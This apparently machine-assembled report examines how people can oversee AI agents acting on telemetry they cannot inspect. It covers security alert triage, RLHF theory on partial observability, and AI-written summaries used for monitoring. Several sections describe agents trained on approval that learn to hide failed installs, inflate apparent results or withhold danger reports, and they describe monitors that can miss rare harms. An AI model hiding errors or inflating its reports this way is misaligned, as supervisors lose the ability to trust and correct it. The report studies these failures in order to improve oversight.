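# Overseeing AI agents whose observations people cannot inspect

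## What it means to supervise an agent whose inputs people cannot inspect

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text, such as querying databases, changing settings, running programs or moving machines. Some agents work from telemetry, the measurements and event records that machines send automatically to a central system. One agent might read a company's network logs and disconnect a computer that looks infected; another might read the sensors on a pump and slow the pump down. A person, the supervisor, is still responsible for what the agent does, but usually cannot look at the data it acted on and has to judge its work from a report.

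Employers and their staff have always had a version of this problem, which economists call information asymmetry. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a job candidate who knows more about their own competence than the employer does. The gap can remain even after the work is done. AI agents add a further difficulty, because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an agent "knows" or whether it reports this accurately.

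### From the world to the supervisor

The chain from an event to the person who answers for it has six links: the world, the sensors, the agent's input, the agent's action, the report and the supervisor. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives a warehouse example. An item sits on a top shelf whose bracket has partly collapsed. A wheeled robot arm carries depth cameras and force sensors, and their readings form its input. It proposes a fast, long-reach grasp, which would shift the load and bring the stack down into the aisle. The floor operator has no background in robotics and cannot read the sensor stream, and instead receives dropped-load alarms, notices of blocked aisles and logs of how long each pick took.

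Even after seeing the outcome, the operator may not know whether the grasp was safe. In Tong's invented figures, the dangerous grasp topples the stack 70% of the time, but 10% of the time the pick looks normal and the instability appears only later. A perfectly safe grasp gives that same result 5% of the time. Theorists call this partial observability, meaning that the operator sees only part of what determines whether an action was good.

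Information can also be lost before it reaches the agent. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* that a single security incident can produce millions of log entries, far more than a language model can take in at once. Their system therefore runs a library of prepared queries over the logs and gives the model only a selection of the results. If no query covers a new kind of attack, evidence of it may be in the logs but never reach the agent. The supervisor would then miss it too, as would any report that relies on the same queries.

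The intermediary, meaning whatever turns the raw data into a report a supervisor can review, may be a separate system or the agent itself. If it is the agent, the supervisor is judging the agent by its own account. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call an agent's work verifiable only when people can check its success, policy compliance and important side effects against evidence outside the model's own narrative. They also separate the model from the "harness", the software around it that supplies tools, memory and permissions. This distinction is useful because a harness can keep records that the model did not write.

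*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it mattered whether people could inspect an agent's inputs. The researchers spent fourteen months inside a university's security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, and built an AI assistant for its analysts. At first the assistant presented what it had looked up as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating the queries by hand. The researchers then had the harness capture a screenshot of the source page at each lookup, which the text-only model could not have made up. Analysts kept at least some of those screenshots in 95 of the next 105 tickets. Only three tickets predate the change, so the before-and-after comparison is weak evidence. These analysts could check the assistant's evidence one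 ticket and a few lookups at a time, which the supervisors in the rest of this report mostly cannot do.

### Four reasons the input is out of reach

Large companies collect their logs in a central store called a SIEM (security information and event management system). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites practitioner reports of such systems taking in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. Someone who read one record a second without stopping would need about 317 years to read ten billion.

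**Speed.** Sometimes people could manage the data, but the system acts before they can review it. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues describe a router at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois that has blocked the addresses behind some alerts in real time since 2020, with no person involved. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed the same difficulty in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that an operator cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, because the computer decides faster and weighs more factors. The operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and Bainbridge called even that "an impossible task" where engineers had installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency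 kill-switches and rollbacks might not work when agents interact with one another at superhuman speed.

The form of an input can keep people from understanding it. A network packet may fit on one printed page, but a reader can learn almost nothing from it because it is a string of bytes, often encrypted. A vibration sensor on a bearing may give thousands of readings a second, which software turns into a spectrum showing how strongly the bearing shakes at each frequency. A vibration engineer can read that spectrum but the shift manager probably can't, so this obstacle depends on who is looking. Text logs are easier to read but only a little more helpful, since an attack may unfold over days and leave traces in several kinds of log, and Cadet and colleagues note that no individual entry reveals the whole attack.

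Nobody can watch the video from 3,000 robotaxis, even though the video from any one of them is easy to watch. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that its fleet had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, with about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time. That is about one person for every 43 vehicles, though not every vehicle is on the road at once. The fleet covers more than four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 in an average hour. It is unknown how much of that driving a person ever looks at. Waymo and six other companies answered a US senator's questions about remote staff, but none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

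The four obstacles call for different remedies. Hiring helps with dispersion but does little about volume, while training helps with form. Neither helps much with speed unless the agent is slowed down.

Many cases are borderline because a person could read the data if given a week. Yang and colleagues examined 227 successful attacks on the Illinois centre over twenty years. Staff detected 66% of them on the same day, but the investigation afterwards, which was mostly manual, took 53 days on average. In one case from November 2021, an attacker got into a database server at 3:42 in the morning, downloaded three files to it two minutes later, and then used it to scan other machines and guess passwords. Analysts were still preparing an image of the server for forensic work on 23 December. They had weeks to examine the evidence, but nobody could have examined it in the two minutes before the download.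 Such data is best treated as uninspectable when the supervisor must quickly approve or stop an action, and as inspectable when the task is to audit the action later.

### Two problems that look similar

People often confuse the problem of inputs they cannot inspect with that of hidden reasoning, where nobody can tell how a system got from its input to its answer. Either problem can occur without the other. A lender's model may use ten figures that are all printed on the application form, yet combine them in a way that no one can follow. An agent may write out every step of its reasoning, beginning with "connections from this machine tripled overnight", but a supervisor who cannot see the connections still cannot tell whether they tripled. Readable reasoning lets a person check that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the person needs some other way to check whether the premises are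 true.

Other tasks are too hard for a person to judge even with everything in view. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight, which *LLM Wardens* (2026) describes as the challenge of evaluating increasingly capable models when people struggle to keep up with the amount and complexity of their output, especially when the model is more capable than its evaluator. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw an AI agent's coding work. They tested the code and reviewed its results, but they did not run the particular check that could have revealed a hidden fault, and they sometimes misread their own test results. Their confidence stayed level across tasks, while their success at finding defects varied widely. More access would not have helped them, whereas the warehouse operator can decide easily once told that the bracket is broken.

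The two difficulties often occur together in a SOC, but a remedy for one may not help with the other. Evidence from coding studies also applies only partly to agents that read telemetry.

### Three workplaces

**The SOC analyst** works through alerts, which are notices from a detection rule or model that some activity may need attention. At the university Banstola and colleagues studied, a first-tier analyst typically checks whether an outside address has a bad reputation, searches the SIEM for the internal address that contacted it, looks up which device held that internal address at the time, and traces the device to a person. The analyst then closes the alert as harmless or escalates it. This first decision, called triage, matters more than its low place in the hierarchy suggests, because a closed alert may get no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation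 Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*). Higher tiers investigate escalated cases and hunt for threats that no alert caught.

Analysts also have information that the agent lacks. The university's AI assistant marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Fifteen of those 26 involved one tunnelling service that looks odd on most networks but is ordinary where students run their own devices. None of the tools the assistant could query contained this information.

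**The control-room operator** watches a physical process through instruments. On American pipelines this person is called a controller, and *Pipeline Safety Control Room Management/Human Factors* (2009), a rule from the federal pipeline regulator, PHMSA, describes the work. Sensors in the field send pressures, flow rates and valve positions to a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which displays them. The controller monitors routine operation, watches for abnormal conditions, and either operates equipment through the system or alerts someone else. A pipeline may run for thousands of miles, mostly underground, so controllers were overseeing things they could not see well before AI was involved. US accident investigators began a study after several spills in which the system had shown signs of a leak some time before the controller began to respond.

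**The fleet supervisor** looks after many machines that mostly run themselves. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's remote staff advise and support its vehicles but do not drive them; only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle. Drone fleets may soon have similar jobs. A proposed US rule for flights beyond the operator's sight would require an "operations supervisor" responsible for overall safety and, as needed, "flight coordinators" who directly oversee the aircraft. Neither would need a remote pilot's certificate, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under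 federal review on 3 December 2026.

### Ten thousand alerts a day

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A security agent at a large company receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 20 come from real attacks. It flags or dismisses each alert, and it may disconnect a machine from the network without asking. One supervisor is on duty, and checking one day's alerts by hand, at ten minutes each, would take that person more than 200 eight-hour shifts.

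The Illinois centre was busy, with between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100 a day and cites reports of well over 10,000, though there is no standard benchmark for comparing these figures.

Suppose that one day's work comes out like this:

| | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Dismissed | 2 | 9,880 | 9,882 |
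| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are real attacks, here 20 of 10,000, or 0.2%. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are real attacks, here 18 of 118, or about 15%. *Recall* is the share of real attacks that the agent flagged, 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of real attacks that it missed, 2 of 20, or 10%, so it and recall always add up to 100%. Accuracy is close to useless here because an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 99.8% of the time.

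Precision is poor because there are so many harmless alerts, even though the agent wrongly flagged only about 1% of them. Ndichu and colleagues describe this as a basic statistical obstacle to triage. Real conditions can be harsher. Yang and colleagues tied only 0.01% of the Illinois alerts to true attacks, a base rate twenty times lower than in the example.

Tsegai and colleagues report a recall of 0.969 for their triage system, meaning it missed 3.1% of attack alerts. But 225 of their 1,247 test alerts came from attacks, a base rate of 18%, and two detection rules produced 220 of those 225 without ever firing on harmless activity in the sample. With hindsight, flagging only the alerts from those two rules would have given a recall of 0.978. The test is therefore much more informative about how agents search for evidence than about how many rare attacks they would miss in ordinary traffic.

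The supervisor in the example can measure precision by having people check the 118 flagged alerts, which is tedious but possible. Recall is harder to measure because it depends on the two attacks among the 9,882 dismissed alerts. A random check of 100 dismissed alerts would find at least one of them about 2% of the time. False alarms are also easier to notice than missed attacks. If the agent disconnects a healthy machine, someone calls the help desk, but a missed attack may produce no complaint.

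Four methods could help this supervisor judge the agent's work. A summary condenses the day's alerts and actions into a text short enough to read. An anomaly flag marks the alerts or machines that depart from a normal pattern, and the supervisor leaves the rest unread. A checkable claim pairs a statement about the data, such as "this machine contacted 250 outside addresses in an hour", with a procedure that tests it without relying on the agent's word. A critic, which is a second system, looks for faults in the agent's conclusion, so the supervisor has its objections as well as the conclusion.

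## What theory says about judging from a partial view

Developers commonly train AI agents on people's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two examples of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. Software fits a scoring rule to their choices, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour that scores well. A company that tries several agents and keeps the one whose reports please the supervisor applies a similar pressure without any training. Either way, the behaviour is selected for how it looks to the judge. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what follows when the judge sees only part of what happened.

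### What the judge sees and believes

The model treats a piece of work as a sequence of states, where a state is everything about the situation at one moment. Each sequence has a *true return*, a number for how good it was by the judge's own values. The agent sees the states, but the judge sees only an observation of each one, such as a line in a log. From these observations, the judge forms a belief about which sequences could have produced them and how likely each one is. The judge's estimate of what the agent achieved, called the *apparent return*, is the average of those sequences' true returns, weighted by that belief.

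People do not choose perfectly, so the model assumes that the judge picks the better-looking sequence more often when the gap is larger:

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × gap))

The gap is A's apparent return minus B's, and β measures how consistent the judge is. When the gap is zero, the judge picks A half the time.

Standard RLHF assumes that the judge sees everything, in which case the apparent and true returns are the same. Enough comparisons then reveal the difference in true return between any two sequences, which is all a training algorithm needs to find the best behaviour. When the view is partial, the same calculation gives the apparent returns instead. Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a fixed observation for each state, RLHF favours whichever agent has the highest average apparent return. Direct preference optimisation, a popular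 alternative that skips the separate scoring rule, has the same problem.

A judge can overrate or underrate a sequence. The overestimation error is the amount by which the judge overrates it, and the underestimation error is the amount by which the judge underrates it; each is zero when the judge errs the other way. Averaged over everything an agent might do, they obey a simple identity:

apparent return − true return = overestimation − underestimation

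Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two faults relative to a reference agent, normally the one with the highest true return.

- **Deceptive inflation**: the agent has a higher overestimation error than the reference agent and also a higher apparent return.
- **Overjustification**: the agent has a lower underestimation error than the reference agent but also a lower true return.

Deceptive inflation makes results look better than they are. Its definition does not mention intent, so an agent can meet it without planning to mislead anyone. Overjustification means giving up some real performance to look good. For example, suppose a doctoral student meets an adviser for one hour a week. If the student describes last week's work in 15 minutes, they have 45 minutes left to plan. Describing it for the whole hour informs the adviser better but leaves no time for planning.

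The main theorem compares the agent that RLHF favours, which has the highest apparent return but not the highest true return, with an agent that has the highest true return but a lower apparent return. If each state always produces the same observation, the favoured agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. Since its apparent return is higher and its true return is lower, its apparent return minus its true return is larger than the other agent's. By the identity, this larger gap requires more overestimation, less underestimation or both. More overestimation together with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is overjustification.

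However, an agent isn't necessarily bad because its behavior looks better than it is. Lang and colleagues also construct cases where the best available action looks this way, and cases where a poor choice looks worse than it is.

### An agent that installs software

In the main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics chips. The judge sees only the log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and a working CUDA earns 10 more, while a failed CUDA installation loses 5. The agent can add a few characters to the command to discard error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace but a success still appears in the log. A hidden failure loses one extra point because the judge dislikes the hiding.

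Suppose CUDA installs correctly half the time. When the log shows only the driver, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there, for a return of 1, or hid a failed CUDA installation, for a return of −5. The log's apparent return is therefore the average of the two, −2.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True return | Apparent return | Overestimation | Underestimation |
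|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Logging errors is the best choice, but RLHF trains the agent to hide them, which is called deceptive inflation. A visible failure brings a return of −4, while a hidden one looks like −2 to the judge.

More suspicion would help here, because if the judge thought a silent log hid a failure with a probability above 5/6 (about 83%), the best behaviour, honest logging, would also look best. But suspicion can also do harm. Suppose that CUDA installs only 10% of the time and that the judge is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which earns 1 point. But stopping looks like hiding to this judge, so its apparent return is −4.4, while an open attempt has a true and apparent return of −2.5. RLHF therefore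 selects an open attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification, because the judge can see from a visible failure that the agent hid nothing. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best behaviour.

A judge can also mistake a lack of output for success. In a second example, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work, using a command that reports only errors. A judge who sees no mention of NumPy and is 90% confident that it installed quietly gives nearly full credit to an agent that never tried to install it. RLHF then selects that behavior, and the judge overrates the result by 4.5 points. If the judge is only 10% confident, RLHF selects an agent that prints a long log nobody wants to read. A security supervisor has a similar problem on a day without flags, since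 there may have been no attacks or the agent may have missed them.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in simulated training runs. The switch between hiding errors and logging them came exactly where the theory predicted, and the NumPy runs matched in all but four settings. The simulated judge followed the model's assumptions, so the runs tested the mathematics more than how real people judge.

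Some evidence comes from human judges. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it was holding the ball and approved. The paper also cites work from 2024 in which language models misled people who had little time or expertise into overrating the models' answers and programs.

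### When knowing the judge's beliefs helps

RLHF goes wrong partly because the algorithm treats the judge's estimates as facts. If developers knew what the judge believed after each observation, they could link the feedback to the events the judge had in mind. Sometimes this is enough to recover the true returns.

In the NumPy example, the ambiguous log has two possible causes, a quiet success or stopping after Python, and feedback on it reveals only a weighted average of their returns. The developers can separate the two returns by using other logs, because a return is the sum of the values of individual states. Trying to install NumPy without Python always fails, so comparing that with doing nothing shows how much a failure lowers the return. Adding that amount back to the return for "Python installed, NumPy failed" gives the return for stopping after Python. The developers know how likely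 the judge thinks each cause is, so they can then work out the return for a quiet success.

It fails in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was discarding error messages. Suppose the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely. A working CUDA is worth 10 points in both. But a scoring rule that gave 0 points for success with logging and 20 for success with hiding would predict the same choices by the judge, because the average is still 10. More comparisons would not show which rule is right, and an agent trained on the second rule would hide its errors.

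Lang and colleagues call what remains the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the returns that leaves the judge's estimates the same and could still come from the values of individual states. Feedback determines the true returns, apart from a constant that affects no decision, exactly when no such change is possible. They took four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed and tested an algorithm that was given the judge's beliefs. It found the best behaviour in three, but they attribute one of those successes to luck because ambiguity remained. They also give a case where ordinary RLHF chooses correctly, while some scoring rules that fit the feedback and the judge's beliefs perfectly lead to a worse choice.

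Changing the observations may be easier than modelling the judge. If the log recorded whether the agent had discarded error messages, each log would match only one course of events, and honest logging would score higher, 3.5 to 3. Lang and colleagues also suggest mixing partial evaluations with some full ones, which take more effort, or letting the judge question the agent, though its answers may not reflect what it knows.

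### Beliefs about features

Because no supervisor holds a probability for every possible history of a computer network, Lang and Forré describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. Each piece of work has certain features to some degree, and after seeing an observation, the judge may believe it has them to a different degree. The judge assigns points to each feature according to their values. Adding up the points for the features the work actually has gives the true return, and adding them up for the features the judge believes it has gives the judge's score.

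The true return is recoverable if the evaluator's beliefs across all the observations are varied enough that adding and scaling them can reproduce every combination of features that really occurs. In one example, an evaluator scores code on vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity, and misses a vulnerability in one piece. If the evaluator never recognises a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are, and the rule inferred from them might even reward vulnerabilities. Adding one piece in which the evaluator does spot a vulnerability solves the problem, even though the evaluator still misses the other, provided the developers know which one the evaluator missed.

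Developers will rarely have an exact model of the judge, so Lang and Forré also ask what an inexact one can do. They prove that a broader model is good enough if it can represent everything the true one can and has no ambiguity of its own. However, a broader model may have more ambiguity. They propose building one from a large AI model, whose internal representations of the full events would supply the features. To model the judge's beliefs, developers would give the same AI model only the observations and instruct it to think "like a typical human evaluator".

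The paper reports no experiments and describes matching the judge's beliefs as the most speculative part of the plan. A model might imitate a person's answers without changing its internal representations. The plan also needs an AI model that recognises the relevant features when people cannot, which is much of what a supervisor of telemetry-reading agents already lacks.

All this work treats the judge's values as the unknown. A security team already knows that it dislikes missed attacks and could write a scoring rule that penalizes them, but it would still need someone to count the missed attacks before it could score an agent.

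### When the agent could warn the judge

An agent that knows more than its supervisor might warn her. Tong studies this in a game where only the agent knows whether its proposed action is safe, and only the supervisor knows how much she values each outcome. The agent can act at once or ask first. If it asks, she can trust the proposal or oversee it, which in the simplest version means stopping it when she expects harm. If it acts without asking, she cannot intervene. Both receive the same payoff, so the agent has no motive to mislead her.

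In the warehouse example, a safe grasp has an expected payoff of 430 and a dangerous one −840. The operator puts the chance of danger at 30%, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and lets the robot proceed. If she does not treat a request for review as evidence of danger, she will approve even after receiving one. Asking would then lower the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so the robot's best choice is not to ask, and it carries out the grasp even when its sensors show that the grasp is dangerous.

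The result changes if the robot and the operator both understand the rule that the robot asks only when a grasp is dangerous. The operator can then infer the danger from the request and stop the grasp. Tong proves that, with two kinds of proposal and two kinds of person, the operator's initial estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask. The robot should ask about a dangerous grasp whenever the chance that the operator would object to it exceeds the points lost by asking divided by the harm avoided, here 100/840 or about 12%. The robot estimates that chance at 50%, so the shared rule gains 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 points per decision on average. Without the shared rule, asking is worthwhile only if the operator also thinks danger is more than about 34% likely.

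So serious harm is possible even when the agent and the person want the same thing. Requests must also be selective, since a robot that asked before every grasp would give the operator no information. But the proof depends on the agent and the person sharing a payoff. An agent trained on approval could score better by not reporting a danger that the judge would never trace back to the agent.

### Relaxing the assumptions

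**The judge's beliefs are known.** Only the remedy needs this assumption. The theorem about deceptive inflation and overjustification holds even if the judge's beliefs are unreasonable. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. This guarantee weakens when observations barely distinguish one set of values from another. Beliefs also vary between people, so a model of one supervisor may not fit another.

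The problem would not arise if the judge knew exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works, and reasoned perfectly. The judge would then know that a silent log from an agent that hides errors means a failure. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions unrealistic.

A judge cannot make up for a partial view by voting strategically. Suppose the best action and a worse one usually look identical to the judge, but the best one occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If the judge favours the shared appearance, RLHF selects the worse action, which produces that appearance every time. If the judge favours the third outcome, RLHF selects whichever action produces that outcome most often, which is again not the best one.

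The theorem assumes that the agent optimises fully. A real agent may never find the behaviour with the highest apparent return, because no company collects unlimited comparisons and training is imperfect. But the reasoning behind the theorem holds for any two agents. If switching from one to the other raises the average apparent return and lowers the average true return, the switch involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

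The invented security agent raises 100 false alarms a day and misses 2 of 20 attacks. Suppose the company tries a quieter setting that flags 30 alerts, of which 12 are real attacks, so the agent misses 8. If each false alarm counts as −1 and each missed attack as −50, the true return falls from −200 to −418. But the supervisor sees only the flagged alerts and assumes that either setting misses two attacks, so the return seems to improve from −200 to −118. Choosing the quieter setting is deceptive inflation, even though nobody trained the agent to look good.

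The more strongly an agent is optimised, the more likely it is to find such options, including ones its developers never considered. An agent that writes its own reports or can alter the measurements has more such options available. Lang and colleagues exclude that case by assuming that observations depend only on the state of the environment.

The assumption that the judge never learns from outcomes matters most where outcomes are easy to see. Lang and colleagues give their judge no memory, but in Tong's repeated game the operator revises her estimate of danger after every grasp. A single dangerous grasp is always enough to make her start intervening. Most such grasps topple the stack or drop the item, which removes her doubt about the danger. Even if the result looks normal at first, her estimate rises from 30% to 46%, past the 34% at which she starts to intervene.

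Learning takes much longer when outcomes carry little information. Tong proves that the expected number of rounds is roughly the distance from the starting estimate to the threshold, measured in log-odds, divided by the average information in each outcome. Suppose a faulty security agent leads to a complaint on 2% of days and a sound one on 1%. A supervisor who begins with a 1% suspicion and would intervene at 34% needs 1,000 to 1,200 days on average, or about three years. The calculation assumes that the agent stays the same, so an update every few months could keep the supervisor from ever reaching 34%.

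The agent can shorten the wait by asking. In one version of the game, the operator ignores the agent's first request but takes it into account from the next round. The first dangerous grasp still goes ahead, but she stops the later ones.

A judge who learns to distrust the agent does not always improve its behaviour, either. In the CUDA example with a 10% chance of success, the agent should not try to install CUDA at all, but a judge who learned to distrust silent logs would only make it fail visibly instead of hiding its failures.

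## Summaries of data that nobody reads

A summary is a shortened account of data, and its author chooses what to leave out. It is lossy, meaning that nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) say they already use language models to help draft summaries for executives and customers who don't know the technical terms. Some have also tried AI-assisted incident reports, because analysts spend so much time filling in templates.

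A summary can contain a *factual error*, which is a statement the data do not support, or an *omission*, which is a fact in the data that the reader needed but the summary leaves out. Suppose the invented security agent's supervisor reads this summary at the end of the day: "The agent reviewed 10,000 alerts. It flagged 118 and dismissed the rest, which came mostly from software updates and mistyped passwords. It disconnected three machines." If the agent actually disconnected four machines, the last sentence is a factual error. The summary also omits the evidence of the two missed attacks, and it would do so even if every sentence were true.

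Errors in a summary are easier to look for than omissions. A checker can take one sentence, such as one about disconnected machines, and search the data for support. To find an omission, the checker has to read the data until they find something the summary should have included, which can take much of the time the summary was meant to save.

Whether a missing fact counts as an omission also depends on the reader's job. An engineer repairing a server needs to know its software version, but a manager deciding whether to notify customers probably doesn't.

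### How hierarchical summarization works

In October 2024, Anthropic released a feature that lets its Claude models operate a computer by clicking buttons and typing. A single click is hard to judge on its own because the user may be testing a website or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Companies usually monitor AI use with classifiers, programs that score each interaction for harm, but separate scores do not show patterns across interactions. Developers also train classifiers on harms they have already thought of.

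In February 2025 Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, described what Anthropic added to its classifiers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarizes each interaction separately. It reduces up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), along with any images, to a few hundred. Every summary has the same structure, covering what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the languages used.
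2. The model reads hundreds of these interaction summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary. This breaks down the user's activity by type, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
3. The model assigns a harm tier, using instructions that define each tier and give examples. The tier helps decide which users a person will review. The instructions also ask for anything overtly harmful that the definitions don't cover, and in this way the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.
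4. A reviewer reads the usage summary. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a possible violation, they open the cited interactions and a random sample of others. Anthropic can then warn or ban the user.

Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful behaviour that Anthropic found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts the method to study how AI agents change during training, compressing the data by a factor of about 180. A model cut each record of about 50,000 tokens to about 10,000, then condensed each group of 36 summaries into one of about 10,000 tokens. Each final summary therefore covered about 1.8 million tokens of the original records. A second model read 50 of these final summaries and proposed hypotheses about how the agents had changed.

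### What Anthropic measured

Members of Anthropic's Safeguards team tested the first step by comparing interaction summaries with the original interactions, which came from real customers and from colleagues deliberately misusing the system. The raters judged whether each summary was accurate (free of invented content) and complete (capturing everything important), answering "Yes", "Mostly", "Partially" or "No". They rated 96% of the summaries "Mostly" or better for accuracy and 98% for completeness, which the team considered sufficient for judging harm. Because "Mostly" allowed minor gaps, some of the summaries in that 98% may have been incomplete. Sumers and colleagues do not report how many summaries the team rated.

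Usage summaries built from hundreds of interaction summaries suit repeated behaviour better than rare events. If each of 300 interaction summaries has an independent 2% chance of being seriously incomplete, an average of six will be, and the chance that all 300 are adequate is only about 0.2%. These gaps hardly matter for a click farm, which repeats the same actions. But a break-in may leave its decisive trace in a single interaction, and if the summary of that interaction omits it, the usage summary cannot include it.

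Sumers and colleagues say the quality of usage summaries is harder to measure because these contain more abstract inferences. They calculated the precision and recall of the harm tiers by treating the reviewers' judgements as correct. But under the procedure they describe, a reviewer opened the originals only after agreeing that the summary looked suspicious. If a summary made a harmful user look harmless, the reviewer had no reason to check the originals, and the mistake would not have counted against the system. This can make the measured recall too high. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which arises when mainly the patients who test positive get the definitive test.

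### Google's test with security analysts

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, found many more faults. They took 50 closed incidents at Google from 2022 and 2023, ten each of cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model now several generations old, summarized each one. In the first experiment, 15 of the study's 18 analysts read an incident's ticket, where investigators had recorded what they found and did, and chose between the AI summary and the one a colleague had written at the time.

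The analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. They said the AI had included inaccuracies in 42% of the comparisons and left out important details in 35%. Omissions were most common in the malware comparisons, at 62%. One AI summary did not mention that investigators had found no evidence of anyone using an exposed key. Another implied that malware had been blocked before it ran, when its first stage had run. A third stated that a project's owner was working to improve security, which the ticket did not mention.

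People also leave things out. In 41% of the comparisons, analysts credited the AI summary with relevant details, many of which were missing from the human one. But they found factual faults in the human summaries only 4% of the time. In this study, the AI differed from the human writers more clearly in its inaccuracies than in its omissions.

These results do not contradict Anthropic's, because Anthropic's raters asked whether a summary was good enough for judging harm, while Google's analysts compared summaries with an expert's work. Some of Google's analysts complained that technical details were missing, but the prompt had told the model to write two or three sentences without technical words, code or dates. Some of those omissions may have come from the instructions more than from the model.

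In a second experiment, analysts edited 75 AI drafts while consulting the tickets. They reported adding detail to 72% of the drafts and correcting facts in 59%. The changes were often small, but 43% of the drafts needed more than a little extra detail and 44% more than a little factual correction. Half of the drafts changed by 27% or more. Two analysts new to the study then compared the edited versions with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons, rated the two equal in 11% and preferred the original in 11%.

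This result may not be due entirely to the AI draft. Analysts had written the originals during real incidents, possibly in a hurry, whereas the editors had time to concentrate on the text. In the second experiment, analysts also wrote summaries from scratch under the same calm conditions, but Kramer and colleagues left these out of the final comparison. More importantly, the editors could correct the drafts because they had the tickets. A supervisor who has only the AI's summary can improve its wording but cannot add the missing facts.

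Writing the summary is also a way to check the investigation. One analyst valued writing summaries because it "forces me to zoom out of the details", which helps confirm that the investigation has answered its original questions. If a model writes the summary, someone else has to make that check.

### What later systems improve

Recent work has reduced unsupported statements. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, built a system that writes reports on long, multi-stage attacks. Other software first estimates how far the attack has progressed, picks out the most relevant connections between programs, files and machines, and chooses a response. A language model writes a report from these outputs, and a checker breaks the report into single claims and looks for each one in the evidence. If too few claims have support, the model writes the report again. The score is:

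faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the report

It rose from 0.68 to 0.92, so the share of unsupported claims fell from 32% to 8%.

The formula does not count omissions, so a report containing a single claim would score a perfect 1 if that claim were supported. The system also penalizes reports that exceed a set length. The checker compares the report with the other software's output, not with the telemetry. If that software missed an infected machine, a report that never mentions the machine could still count as perfectly faithful.

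In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested whether summaries help an AI investigator answer questions about security incidents. The investigator runs security tools and answers 229 questions about 25 incidents, and a summarizer condenses the tools' output before the investigator uses it. When the output is too long, the summarizer works through it in segments and updates one running summary. GPT-5 correctly answered an average of 88% of the questions about network traffic with the summarizer and 82% without it. For copies of computer memory, it scored 76% with the summarizer and 65% without it. On malware samples and on a mixed group that included phishing emails, where there was often less text to condense, GPT-5 scored about one percentage point lower with the summarizer.

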